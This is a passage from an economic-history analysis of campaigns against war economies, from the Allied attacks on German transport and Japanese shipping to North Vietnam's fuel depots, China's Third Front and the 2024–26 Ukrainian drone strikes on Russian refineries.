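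In September and October the Allies attacked much more heavily, hitting bridges, lines, moving trains and the marshalling yards where railwaymen sorted wagons into trains. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell for the rest of the war:

| Week | Freight cars loaded | Fall since August |
|---|---|---|
| Ending 19 August 1944 | 900,000 | – |
| Last week of October 1944 | 700,000 | 22% |
| Ending 23 December 1944 | 550,000 | 39% |
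| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 | 76% |

The waterways failed sooner. On 23 September bombers closed the Dortmund–Ems and Mittelland canals, which linked the Ruhr with the north coast and central Germany. By 14 October the Rhine had closed as well, after a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne. Barges could no longer take coal to southern Germany, so the damaged railways had to carry more of it.

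The historian Alfred Mierzejewski, in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (2007), puts coal at the centre of his explanation. He argues that German industry depended to an extraordinary degree on trains and barges delivering enough coal on time, and that the railway was central to Speer's finely balanced system for making and distributing arms. A plant that had survived the bombing could therefore still stop because a distant rail yard or canal had closed.

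According to the Survey's records, the railway's Essen division, which handled most of the coal leaving the Ruhr, supplied 21,400 cars a day for loading coal at the beginning of 1944. After the September raids it supplied about 12,000, mostly for deliveries within the Ruhr, and by January 9,000. In February the Allies cut off the district almost completely. Because the locomotives also burned coal, each loss of coal traffic reduced the railway's ability to carry more. The railway confiscated much of the coal it carried, but its own stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half days' in February. By March some divisions in the south had less than a day's supply, and locomotives stood idle for lack of coal.

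Deliveries of manufactured parts were disrupted even before deliveries of coal, because parts travelled in small lots that had to pass through the marshalling yards, whereas coal could move in whole trainloads. The disruption hurt the aircraft industry in particular, because its workshops had been dispersed across the country.

Steel production in the Ruhr fell by 80% between June and the end of 1944. Bombs damaged some furnaces and rolling mills, but did most harm by cutting off electricity, gas, water and transport. Across Germany and the occupied countries, monthly steel output fell from 2.57 million tons in July to 1 million in December, with almost a third of the drop due to lost territory. The steel shortage did not decide the war, since some industries still had comfortable stocks at the end.

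The transport campaign took longer than the oil campaign to affect military supply. Total industrial output held up fairly well through November but fell sharply from December. Military trains had priority over all other traffic, and the army could still assemble its forces for the Ardennes offensive by rail. Couriers travelled with tank shipments so that they could get off a stranded train and report where it was. The Survey nevertheless judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the German economy, and on 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that collapse was inevitable within four to eight weeks.

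### The destruction of Japan's merchant fleet

Japan depended on imports much more than Germany did. It had almost no oil and no bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and its steelmakers needed foreign iron ore and coking coal. Its economic potential was about a tenth of America's. Japan entered the war with some 6 million tons of merchant ships over 500 gross tons, but its army and navy took more than 4 million tons. They ran their fleets separately from the civilian fleet, so empty ships often passed each other in opposite directions.

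During the war Japan built, captured or requisitioned 4.1 million tons of shipping to add to its existing fleet. American and Allied forces sank or disabled 8.9 million tons. Submarines accounted for 55% of the losses, carrier aircraft for 16% and mines for 9%. When Japan surrendered, it had 1.8 million tons afloat, but only 650,000 tons of steel ships in its home waters could still sail, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation, 1941-1945* (1947).

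The number of ships sunk understates the damage to Japan's shipping. Japan had made little preparation to protect its merchant ships and organised convoys late. Ships then lost time waiting for convoys to form, sailed at the speed of the slowest ship and took roundabout routes. In the last months of the war, convoys and detours reduced the freight each ship moved by 43%.

These delays helped cut Japan's oil imports even though its tanker fleet barely shrank during 1944. The fleet stood at a record 837,000 tons in January and, thanks to new construction and conversions, still had about 800,000 serviceable tons in December. Oil imports had averaged about 1.5 million barrels a month in the first half of 1943. In July 1944 only 360,000 barrels arrived, although Japan lost just 48,000 tons of tankers that month. A convoy from Singapore now took more than three weeks because ships hugged the Chinese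 coast and anchored at night. In October and November imports averaged less than 300,000 barrels a month, partly because Japan put reinforcing the Philippines ahead of bringing oil home. Imports ceased by April 1945.

The United States did not specifically order submarines to hunt for tankers until 1944. The Survey's transport analysts thought that if submarines had concentrated on the tanker routes from mid-1942, Japan might have faced an acute fuel shortage at the end of 1943 rather than a year later.

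Japan's imports of sixteen major commodities fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. Attacks on ships were not the only cause. Import tonnage had peaked in 1937, and Japan needed less foreign cotton once the war had closed its export markets. But imports of materials that Japan badly wanted later fell too. By the middle of 1944, imports of coal and iron ore had fallen by two-thirds. Bauxite imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of that year to 30,000 in the third.

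Japanese steel mills could in theory have made 13.6 million tons in 1944, but they made 5.9 million because they were short of ore. Officials gave what steel they had to the most urgent programmes, leaving less for tanks, trucks, heavy guns and civilian goods. Aircraft production rose from 700 a month in the summer of 1942 to 2,572 in September 1944. By November there was too little steel left to divert from other uses, and total war production began to fall.

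The shortages also reached the armed forces. The share of army supplies shipped from Japan that was sunk rose from 17% in 1943 to 30% in 1944 and 50% in 1945. A lack of tankers limited the fleet's movements, and low stocks of aviation petrol forced drastic cuts in pilot training and even in combat missions.

Japan's last shipping routes closed in 1945. On 27 March, B-29 heavy bombers began dropping mines in straits and harbours. The mines sank or disabled more than 670,000 tons of ships and kept damaged ones from reaching repair yards. Shipping through the ports of Kobe and Osaka fell from 720,000 tons a month in 1942 to 44,000 by the summer of 1945. In April 1945 the Japanese government assigned almost all its remaining ships to carry food and salt, giving up most industrial imports to keep the population alive.

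### Bombing factories that lacked materials

American bombers began regular raids on Japan from the Mariana Islands in November 1944, the same month that Japanese war production began to fall. This timing makes the effects of blockade and bombing easier to separate in Japan than in Germany. The Survey estimated that even without air raids on Japan, the loss of imports would have left war production 40 to 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945.

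Allied aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on the Japanese home islands, compared with 1,360,000 tons on Germany, but the physical destruction was similar because Japan's targets were smaller and more vulnerable and its defences were weaker. About 104,000 tons fell on 66 cities, most of it after the Americans switched to night attacks with incendiary bombs on 9 March 1945. Within ten days they had burned 31 square miles of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. By the end of the war they had destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of the cities they attacked, and about 30% of Japan's urban population had lost their homes.

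Much of this bombing hit industries already short of materials. The table shows the Survey's estimates of the capacity lost to air attack and dispersal, and its explanation of what limited production in July 1945.

| Industry | Capacity lost | Output as a share of the 1944 peak | Main limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | 83% | Under 15% of 1943 output | Crude oil |
| Aluminium | 35% (all light metals) | 9% | Bauxite |
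| Shipbuilding | 15% | 25% | Steel |
| Army weapons | 30% | 45% | Steel, for heavy weapons |
| Airframes | 60% | 40% | Dispersal and bomb damage |
| Aircraft engines | 75% | 25% | Bomb damage and unfinished dispersal, with special steels also scarce |

Japan's shipyards still had 85% of their capacity but were working at 25% of their peak, so wrecking more of them would have made little difference. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the Japanese economy was in large measure "being destroyed twice over". Its transport analysts said the attacks on oil targets largely duplicated what the shipping campaign had already done. The Survey's *Effects of Air Attack on Osaka Kobe Kyoto* likewise describes raids on an industrial region already short of materials, equipment and skilled workers.

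Bombing also added to the decline. The Survey compared plants with more than 50 workers in 39 Japanese cities. By July 1945 production had fallen to 54% of its 1944 peak in undamaged plants and 27% in damaged ones, with an average of 35% across all plants. Air attack therefore accounted for roughly 19 percentage points of the loss in these cities, the difference between 54% and 35%. The other 46 points were lost even in plants that had not been hit. The comparison is imperfect because undamaged plants lost workers and supplies as a result of the raids, but may also have received materials meant for damaged plants. The Survey thought these effects cancelled out or that the estimate slightly understated the effect of bombing.

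Bombing did the most harm where the blockade was not yet the main limit on production. Plants with fewer than 250 workers produced half of Tokyo's industrial output, and many of them supplied parts for radios and radar. The city raids burned many of these plants, and radar production fell because of the lost capacity rather than a shortage of materials.

### The cost of late dispersal

In their first raids from the Marianas, before 9 March 1945, American bombers dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs, almost all aimed at the aircraft industry and especially at engine plants. They flew at about 30,000 feet and put fewer than 10% of their bombs in the target area. But they hit the main engine plants often enough to persuade the Japanese that they would eventually lose them all.

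The authorities then ordered the whole industry to disperse quickly. They had put this off because the forces in the Pacific constantly needed more aircraft and any move would have interrupted deliveries. As a result, the tunnels and scattered buildings were not ready, nor were the roads, railway spurs and power connections they needed. Shortages of cobalt, nickel and chrome for special steels had begun to reduce engine output in mid-1944. After dispersal began, output fell steeply.

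Bombers then destroyed many airframe plants before the plants had finished moving. In July 1945 disruption from dispersal was still the main limit on airframe production. Engine makers could not even use all their small stocks of special steel, because their old plants were in ruins and the new ones were unfinished. Dispersal had also badly disrupted German aircraft makers, but they had started earlier and had many more spare machines. In Japan a fairly light attack caused large losses because the industry moved too late and all at once.

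It is hard to say how many fewer aircraft Japan built because of dispersal alone. The Survey's figures for lost capacity combine dispersal with bomb damage, and Japan was running out of aluminium and special steel in any case. Any higher rate of production would have exhausted the aluminium, so Japan could not have sustained its 1944 output for long even without the hasty dispersal.

### The railway attack that did not happen

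By the summer of 1945 Japan relied on its railways to move coal and food that had once gone by sea. Most through traffic on the main island used two lines. A tunnel connected them to the coal mines of Kyushu at one end, and ferries connected them to the mines of Hokkaido at the other. American aircraft hardly attacked the railways, and trains were running through Hiroshima 48 hours after the atomic bomb.

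The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 650 B-29 sorties carrying 5,200 tons of bombs could have cut Japan's rail network into isolated zones. The Survey's transport analysts added that keeping the lines closed might have required a similar or somewhat greater effort each month. For comparison, B-29s dropped 42,700 tons on Japan in July 1945 alone.

The two attacks that came closest to testing their view support it. Carrier aircraft sank or damaged all twelve of the Hokkaido ferries in July 1945. That month an attack on a bridge in Kyushu closed a main line for more than six weeks, while a temporary road bridge carried about six carloads a day across the gap. Japan had not even stockpiled timber for emergency bridges. Still, American planners had often underestimated how fast Germany could repair damage, and an estimate made after the war is weaker evidence than the results of an actual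 campaign.

### Control of the air and sea, and the advancing armies

These results depended on the attackers' ability to return repeatedly. The Americans lost 27% of their bombers in a day over Schweinfurt in October 1943, but only 22 aircraft in 1,595 sorties, or 1.4%, over Japan's cities in March 1945. The oil campaign also required repeated attacks, since Leuna recovered whenever the bombers stayed away. Ukraine later faced the same problem when it attacked Russian refineries. The Survey considered control of the air essential to the result in Germany. In the Pacific, submarines could operate in waters that the enemy controlled, but the later attacks by carriers, bombers and minelayers depended on winning control of the sea and capturing islands for bases.

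Germany and Japan were also losing on the ground or at sea, so one objection is that the attacks succeeded too late for anyone to separate their effect from that of the advancing armies. This objection is strongest for the German economy as a whole, because in late 1944 Germany was losing territory, mines, factories and soldiers while its railways were failing. The Survey acknowledged that the effects of the economic collapse had not fully reached the front lines when Allied troops overran them.

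The argument that production fell because Germany lost territory is much weaker for oil. The synthetic plants had lost two-thirds of their output by June 1944, before Soviet troops reached the Romanian oilfields, and Leuna's production repeatedly stopped after raids and resumed after repairs. Movements of the front do not explain that pattern. It remains uncertain how much the lost fuel contributed to the final defeat, because German units short of petrol were also outnumbered and under attack.

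Japan's steel industry began to decline before regular bombing started, so the blockade almost certainly did great damage. But the blockade and the American advance each made the other more effective. When Japan tried to reinforce the Philippines in late 1944, it lost more than 1.3 million tons of merchant ships in three months, over a third of its remaining merchant fleet. It would hardly have risked so many ships without an invasion to resist. The loss of the islands then closed most of the route to the southern oilfields.

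Fighting also made each shortage more harmful. The German army had to burn petrol on two fronts as production collapsed, so it could not build up stocks as an inactive army could. Germany and Japan both fit Broadberry and Harrison's conclusion that economic attack needs fighting forces to press the enemy. The Survey judged that Germany's armies would have been unable to fight effectively within a few months even without an invasion of the homeland, but Allied and Soviet troops invaded before that judgment could be tested.

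## Dispersed and buried industry: North Vietnam and China, 1964–80

Germany and Japan armed their forces from their own factories, which enemy bombers could reach. North Vietnam made few of its own weapons and got the rest from the Soviet Union and China, whose factories the United States could not bomb without starting a much larger war. China feared that the war in Vietnam would spread, and in 1964 it began building a second industrial base in its interior mountains.

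### The raids on North Vietnam's fuel depots

In early 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam to stop it from sending men and supplies to the communist forces in the South. By November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted to attack the country's fuel depots. North Vietnam imported its fuel, used more each month as it put more trucks on the road, and kept nearly all of it in a few large tank farms. The CIA's *Effect of Destruction of North Vietnamese Petroleum Storage Facilities on the War* put bulk storage capacity at 190,000 tons. Haiphong and Hanoi had about 60% of this capacity, and eleven sites had 95%.

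Walt Rostow, who had studied German targets for the Enemy Objectives Unit, was advising President Johnson in May 1966 when he urged the attack on North Vietnam's oil depots because of what the oil campaign had done to Germany. The CIA was less hopeful. It estimated in June that losing the depots would not by itself stop North Vietnam's essential war activities. Both views appear in *Air War in the North*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

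The raids began on 29 June 1966. On 8 July Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Pacific commander that the president wanted the "strangulation" of the fuel system to come first. The monthly ceiling on attack sorties rose from 8,100 to 10,100. By the end of July American aircraft had destroyed 70% of the capacity at the large sites, but only 7% at the known small, dispersed sites.

North Vietnam had begun preparing for this a year earlier, in the summer of 1965, by importing more fuel, burying small tanks and leaving drums along its roads. After the raids wrecked the Haiphong fuel docks, tankers anchored offshore and unloaded, usually at night, into barges that carried the fuel to hundreds of hidden places along the inland waterways. More fuel arrived already in drums, which bombers could hardly find.

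American estimates of storage capacity show the change:

| Type of site | End of July 1966 | End of 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About 50,000 tons | About 26,000 tons |
| Medium and small | About 25,000 tons | 58,000–68,000 tons |
| Total | About 75,000 tons | 84,000–94,000 tons |

Total capacity apparently grew during five months of attacks, though some of the increase may have come from sites that analysts had missed in July. Each new target held so little fuel that by August the attacks took too many aircraft, crews and munitions to be worthwhile. In September the Pacific command stopped giving fuel first priority. That month the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported no evidence of a fuel shortage in North Vietnam.

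In comparing North Vietnam with Germany, Rostow overlooked the difference between making fuel and storing it. The Leuna plant made fuel, so Germany lost more production every day it stood idle. The tanks at Haiphong only held fuel made in other countries, and when bombers burned them, North Vietnam lost the contents but could still receive the next shipload. McNamara told senators in January 1967 that imports were probably as high as if the United States had never struck the Haiphong docks.

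### The JASON study

In April 1966 McNamara asked a group of leading scientists to study the war over the summer. They worked through JASON, a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses that brought in outside academics. The group eventually grew to 67 people, including the institute's own staff. Their report on the bombing, which the Pentagon Papers reproduce at length, found that as of July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level.

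They gave several reasons. North Vietnam was a farming country whose industry made little of military value, and it contributed to the war mainly by sending men and foreign supplies south. The forces there needed so few outside supplies that moving them took only a small fraction of the transport network's capacity. Trucks carrying supplies through Laos used less than 5% of North Vietnam's fuel, and the forces in the South needed none of it. Even a severe fuel shortage would have hit other users first, as Olson's argument about inessential uses would predict. The country also had underemployed workers who could repair the damage.

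Foreign aid more than covered the losses. Intelligence analysts put the measurable damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966, while Soviet and Chinese aid in 1965 alone was worth $250–400 million. Much of that aid was weapons, but the $100–150 million of economic aid exceeded the damage by itself. Some of the aid would have come without the bombing. However, the Soviet Union had almost cut off its aid between 1962 and 1964, and the bombing encouraged it to give more. In July 1966 Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, used the fuel raids as a reason to ask China for more help.

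The fuel campaign was only a month old in July 1966, so the scientists' main finding mostly concerns the earlier bombing. They examined the fuel raids separately and doubted that these had caused more than temporary, local shortages, and evidence from later that year supports their view.

Military leaders objected to such assessments, and in October 1966 the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) complained in a report that the assessments missed the extent of "disruption and upheaval" inside North Vietnam and the real state of morale. The CIA's *Effectiveness of Bombing in North Vietnam* does describe disruption, including consumer shortages, evacuated cities and a major diversion of labour to repairs, and judges that the raids limited the country's capacity for open aggression. But the agency also concluded that the raids had not achieved the campaign's purpose, which was to reduce North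 Vietnam's ability to support the fighting in South Vietnam and Laos.

The Joint Chiefs also blamed political limits and wanted to mine Haiphong and other ports. The JASON scientists agreed that the limits had made the bombing less effective, but doubted that lifting them would change the result, because few supplies had to get through and the Soviet Union and China were very willing to replace losses. They found no firm basis for saying whether any feasible amount of bombing would work. Intelligence agencies had counted destroyed targets in great detail without working out how the damage affected the war in the South.

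### China's Third Front

In April 1964 the Chinese General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, exposed to air raids or a nuclear strike. Mao Zedong proposed dividing China into three zones and building a base for heavy industry in the most remote, the Third Front. Other leaders were still repairing the economy after the famine of 1959–61 and preferred to invest in farming, consumer goods and the coast. They gave the plan firm support only in August, after the Gulf of Tonkin incident and the first American air strikes on North Vietnam. China had also fallen out with the Soviet Union, which had troops on China's northern border.

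Historians disagree about how far fear explains the decision. Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), the first serious study of the programme, describes it as a response to a perceived threat and says China's leaders broadly supported it. Covell Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front* (2020), argues that Mao used the international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance to another industrial drive.

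The Chinese government ordered planners to put key factories close to mountains, to disperse and hide them, and in some cases to build them in caves. The factories also needed a railway nearby for speed and heavy freight. According to *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou 2017), officials first chose a site in western Hunan for the Second Automobile Works, one of the largest projects, but worried that the valleys there were not steep enough and moved it to Shiyan, in the mountains of Hubei. The Sichuan basin, the only large area of flat land in the region, received few factories.

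China began building the Third Front in the south-west, facing the Americans in Vietnam, and later shifted construction to the north-west as the Soviet threat grew. Coastal provinces also built smaller arms complexes in their own hills, known as the Small Third Front. *Afterlives of the Third Front* (Kendall and Meyskens, 2024) reports that the Third Front took nearly 40% of the national budget for capital construction between 1964 and 1980. The state moved nearly 400 enterprises from coastal cities. About 4 million urban workers moved inland, and 11 million rural people worked on the building sites.

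Even after this effort, China still had industry on the coast. By Fan and Zou's count, only 32% of the large and medium-sized factories that China founded between 1964 and 1978 were in the Third Front region, compared with 13% of the older ones. An enemy would still have found most of the country's big plants outside that region.

### What the Third Front cost

Many projects ran several times over budget and finished years late. An official review in 1984 judged only 48% of them successful (Batson, *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, 2020). Naughton writes in *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years* (2024) that many plants produced nothing and many others assembled tiny batches more or less by hand.

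The Second Automobile Works drew some of the best workers and most sophisticated machinery from China's only real car factory. With its workshops scattered among mountain valleys, it made very few trucks, and it eventually moved to Wuhan. The losses from the Third Front therefore include what these people and machines could have produced elsewhere. At a bearing factory in Gansu province, the water was contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water. In 1985, two decades after the programme began, the Jiuquan steelworks produced 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel, and the Shuicheng works produced 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel.

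The remote factories also needed new railways. Building the line between Chengdu and Kunming killed 2,100 workers, and crews had to rebuild many sections because of design errors. Engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the route.

Naughton judged that the programme did more lasting harm to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. The places that received factories did gain something. Fan and Zou found that prefectures (the districts below provinces) with more Third Front investment had larger and more productive private manufacturing sectors in 2004. But they conclude that the country as a whole probably lost, because the region was much less productive than the rest of the country and the investment had no greater side benefits there than it would have had elsewhere.

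Dispersal caused part of this waste, but China was also very poor and built in a hurry, often with large labour brigades instead of machinery. A richer country that spread its factories along existing roads and power lines would pay much less for dispersal.

Nobody attacked the Third Front, so it is evidence of what dispersal costs, not of whether dispersed industry survives. Naughton doubts that small, half-finished machinery plants would have been much use after a nuclear attack, and finds that they never brought any concrete military benefit. The secrecy around the programme is hard to reconcile with its defenders' argument that it signalled China's resolve to fight a long war, since a signal works only if the adversary sees it. A better defence is that the Third Front was insurance, which can be worth buying even if the disaster never comes, but it was extremely expensive and the protection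 it offered was doubtful.

### The trade-off in dispersal

If a government replaces one large factory with ten small ones, each making the complete product, a successful strike on one removes 10% of output instead of all of it. Small sites are also easier to hide, but each worker produces less. The head of German airframe production estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers for the same output. At that rate, the existing workforce would make only 1/1.2, or 83%, of what it made before.

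Let d be the share of output lost to this inefficiency, C the share that attacks would destroy without dispersal, and D the share they would destroy with it. Dispersal raises wartime output only if (1 − d)(1 − D) is greater than 1 − C. With d at 17% and D at 10%, the left side is about 75%, so dispersal raises output only if attacks would otherwise destroy more than a quarter of it. In peacetime nothing offsets the 17% loss, and China bore such losses for more than a decade.

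A government can avoid the peacetime cost of dispersing its factories by waiting until war comes to move them. The Soviet Union moved more than a third of the arms-making capacity in its western regions eastward in 1941–42. But its forces had territory to retreat across while trains carried the factories away, and a surprise nuclear strike would have given China no time to move its own.

If each of the ten workshops makes a different part, however, a strike on any one of them can halt assembly once stocks run out, so the attacker has ten chances to stop production instead of one. The defender has to duplicate each workshop or keep large stocks of parts. Transport also matters much more. If each of ten parts has a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90%. If attacks on the railways lower each chance to 95%, the chance of a complete set falls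 to 60%. German aircraft makers faced this problem in the autumn of 1944.

### Which kinds of production can be split

Production is easy to disperse when workers can do each step separately with small, common tools, and when the half-finished goods are light and keep well. Sewing uniforms, assembling radios or small drones, and building wooden aircraft parts all meet these conditions. Fuel storage is even easier to disperse, because petrol is as useful in a drum as in a large tank.

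Oil refining is much harder to split, because hot liquids and gases flow continuously between connected units and small units cost more for the same output. A vessel's capacity grows with its volume, but the metal needed to build it grows roughly with its surface area, so cost rises with about the two-thirds power of capacity. Replacing one vessel with k smaller ones of the same total capacity therefore multiplies the cost by about the cube root of k. Eight small vessels cost about twice as much as one large one, and 27 about three times as much, before counting the extra pipes, pumps and operators.

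Steelmaking has similar economies of scale. It also needs large amounts of ore, coal and water, and works best when molten iron goes to the next furnace before it cools. China built the early stages of the process in remote places at Jiuquan and Shuicheng, but could not get the later stages to work.

Makers of large solid-fuel rocket motors mix the propellant in big batches and pour it into a casing, where it hardens into a single block. Cracks or gaps in the block can make the motor burst, so a dozen village workshops cannot each make a piece of it. In chip fabrication, each silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns many times to the same expensive machines, in a building with filtered air, very pure water and steady power. A government can build a second plant for either product, but it has to pay for nearly everything again.

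These limits also affect industries that disperse well. A country can assemble drones in hundreds of hidden workshops and still depend on one chip plant or a few engine factories. An attacker who cannot find the workshops will look for those plants instead.

A government can harden plants that it cannot split up, for example by burying them, as Iran later did with missile sites. Burial makes a successful strike less likely, but it leaves just as much production in one place, so a single successful strike still does great harm. It is also a poor fit for some processes, such as refining, which gives off heat and flammable vapour that are dangerous in a tunnel. An underground factory still depends on exposed connections at the surface, as Daimler-Benz found in its gypsum mine.

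## Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, 2024–26

Oil refineries are hard to split up, hide or bury, and Russia depends on 35 large ones. Ukraine began attacking them with long-range drones in 2022. For three years Russia made up for most of the loss, but in November 2026 the attacks cut the amount of oil it processed by about 45% in three weeks. Ukraine doesn't control the air over Russia, as the Allies did over Germany when they bombed its synthetic oil plants in 1944, so it sends enough drones for some to get through.

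Russia stopped publishing precise figures for its oil products in 2024, according to The Insider's *De-crudeification*. *Hitting diesel* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that the government classified most of the remaining data in September 2026. Nearly every figure for Russian refining is therefore an estimate by industry sources or commercial analysts.

### What a drone can damage in a refinery

A refinery first heats crude oil and feeds it into a distillation column, a steel tower that is hottest at the bottom. Most of the oil turns to vapour, and its parts condense at different heights. Naphtha, the light liquid used to make petrol, collects near the top, kerosene and diesel collect lower down, and a heavy residue stays at the bottom. Most of these products then need processing in secondary units before engines can use them. Crackers break heavy molecules into lighter ones, reformers and isomerisation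 units change naphtha so that it burns properly in petrol engines, and hydrotreaters remove sulphur.

All the crude oil has to pass through a distillation column first, but the secondary units usually determine how much saleable petrol a refinery produces. Russian refineries tend to have more distillation capacity than their secondary units can use. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, therefore estimates that a refinery that loses one of two identical columns is likely to lose about 30% of its petrol output, not 50%. For example, if the two columns can process 100 units of crude a day but the secondary units can use the products of only 71, losing a column leaves the secondary units with the products of 50, and petrol output falls by about 30%.

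Distillation units have usually returned to service within weeks. Cracking, isomerisation and hydrotreating units take longer because they need imported parts, according to *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026). Ukrainian planners seem to see distillation units differently. They told the *Financial Times* that primary distillation units, catalyst units and compressors are among the hardest equipment to replace, according to *Running on empty* (Voloshin, 2026). Both views may be right, because crews can patch a damaged distillation column much faster than a factory can build a new one.

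The Moscow refinery's layout made it vulnerable to drones. In 2020 its owner replaced several older processing units with two large ones close together, which made sense in peacetime. In June 2026 drones damaged the unit with 53% of the refinery's capacity, and then the unit with the other 47%. An industry source expected repairs to take at least half a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026). Older refineries with many units are harder to stop. Ukrainian energy expert Oleksandr Kharchenko says in Ukrinform's *With a third of oil refineries shut down* that engineers can always reconnect or bypass something.

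### The raids of 2022–25 and Russia's spare capacity

A Ukrainian drone first hit a Russian refinery on 22 June 2022, at Novoshakhtinsk in the Rostov region, and stopped it for only a few days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine burned half of Russia’s oil refining* (2026). The Insider counts 31 raids on oil, gas and petrochemical plants from 2022 to 2024. The drones had a short range and small warheads, and could not reliably hit the most vulnerable equipment. Ukraine attacked refineries more persistently in the spring and summer of 2024, but most kept running at least in part and restored full output within weeks. Only refineries in the Krasnodar and Rostov regions were close enough for regular attacks.

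In 2025 Ukraine made 77 successful raids, 34 of them from August to October. Around the start of August drones damaged two of the three main units at the Ryazan refinery, south-east of Moscow. That halted about half of its fuel output, and sources expected repairs to take a month, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refinery Capacity Drops Nearly 10% After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). The Volgograd refinery was attacked on 13 and 14 August and had recovered by the 25th, but drones hit it twice more in September.

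That autumn, some news outlets reported that Russia had lost 38% of its refining capacity. Vakulenko explained that the 16 refineries attacked in August and September had a combined capacity of 123 million tonnes a year, out of a national total of 327 million. The 38% figure was therefore an upper limit, because it counted the full capacity of every refinery attacked as lost.

Industry sources told Reuters that Ukrainian strikes had put 20% of Russia's refining capacity offline between August and October. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline* reports that output fell by only 6% in that period, and by 3% over the first ten months of the year.

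Russia's output fell by much less than its refining capacity, mostly because it had spare capacity. It could refine about 6.6 million barrels a day, so losing 20%, or 1.3 million, left 5.3 million. It had been refining about 5.4 million a year earlier, so output would have fallen by only about 2% if every undamaged unit had run at full capacity. Output actually fell by 0.3 million, to 5.1 million, because not every idle unit could replace a damaged one. Idle units therefore made up for about three-quarters of the lost capacity.

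Much of this slack was old equipment that nobody had dismantled. Vakulenko says at least 22% of capacity always stood idle, but his own figures (capacity of 327 million tonnes and output of up to 270 million) give 17%. He also measured a fall in output of up to 9%, which is larger than Reuters found, because he compared August and September with July instead of with the previous year.

Even this modest loss caused petrol shortages. Russia normally made almost twice as much diesel as it used, but only 16% more petrol. If petrol output fell by 10%, as the newspaper *Kommersant* estimated, Russia would still have made about 4% more petrol than it normally used. But summer demand was above average and supplies did not always reach the places that needed them. By the start of October there were reports of supply problems in 57 regions.

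### The campaign of 2026

After a pause in January, Ukraine resumed its attacks in mid-March 2026, first against oil ports. Drones hit 16 of the 54 storage tanks at Ust-Luga on the Baltic and stopped shipments for two weeks. During the worst fortnight, the number of loaded tankers leaving Russia's Baltic and Black Sea ports fell by half. But by late April seaborne crude exports were about 500,000 barrels a day above their 2023–25 average. The disruption was temporary because these tanks, like the fuel tanks at Haiphong, only stored oil.

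Ukraine then concentrated on refineries. It attacked them 26 times in April and May, and by July it had struck Russia's largest, at Omsk in Siberia, about 2,500 km from the fighting. S&P Global estimated that drones shut down at least 26 refineries between January and July, and seven of these were still shut in late August.

The attacks eased in October, which gave repair crews time to restore much of the lost output. Reuters' *Recent Ukrainian Attacks Have Reduced Russia's Oil Processing Capacity By 30%* (2026) describes how a ceasefire on energy targets announced by US President Donald Trump then failed to take hold. Ukraine attacked 16 major refineries between 30 October and 25 November, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) reports that Russia's crude processing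 fell from more than 700,000 tonnes a day in late October to about 400,000 by 18 November, by which time the attacks had disrupted or stopped 15 of the 35 largest refineries.

| Period | Crude processed (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 5.1 |
| End of March 2026 | 5.2 |
| April 2026 | 4.7 |
| June 2026 | 3.8–4.1 |
| October 2026, average | 4.2–4.3 |
| End of October 2026 | 5.0 |
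| Mid-November 2026 | 2.9 |
| November 2026, average | 3.2 |

The April figure is an estimate by the data firm OilX, reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russian refining output fell 9.2% in April*. For June, EconoTimes' *Russian Refining Falls to a 20-Year Low* (2026) gives the International Energy Agency's estimate of 3.8 million, and The Public's *Russia has lost around 40 per cent of its oil refining capacity* gives the Kyiv School of Economics' estimate of 4.1 million. The monthly averages for October and November come from another data firm, Kpler. It judged that Russian refining had fallen to levels last seen in 1998–99, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*.

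### Why the strikes of 2026 did more damage

Ukraine attacked refineries 26 times in August and September 2025 and another 26 times in April and May 2026. Refining fell by up to 480,000 barrels a day (9%) in the first period and by up to 700,000 (13%) in the second. Construction at the large TANECO refinery in Tatarstan caused part of the second fall, but Vakulenko also concluded from satellite maps of fires that more drones were reaching their targets and damaging secondary units as well as distillation columns.

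Ukraine also had more drones. In June 2026 one company, Firepoint, was making about 100 of its FP-1 drones a day, of which about 10% reached their targets. By early August, Ukraine was launching about 350 long-range drones a day, by some estimates. The FP-1 that reached Omsk carried a 60 kg warhead, much lighter than the 500-pound bombs of 1944. But a drone can be aimed at a single refinery unit, which is full of hot, flammable oil.

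Repeated attacks made repairs harder. By June 2026 drones had hit the Ryazan refinery fifteen times. Each shutdown and restart stresses the metal by cooling and reheating it, and hasty repairs weaken it further. By August, Voloshin writes, Ukraine was trying to hit each repaired unit again before production could return to normal, as the Allies had done at Leuna.

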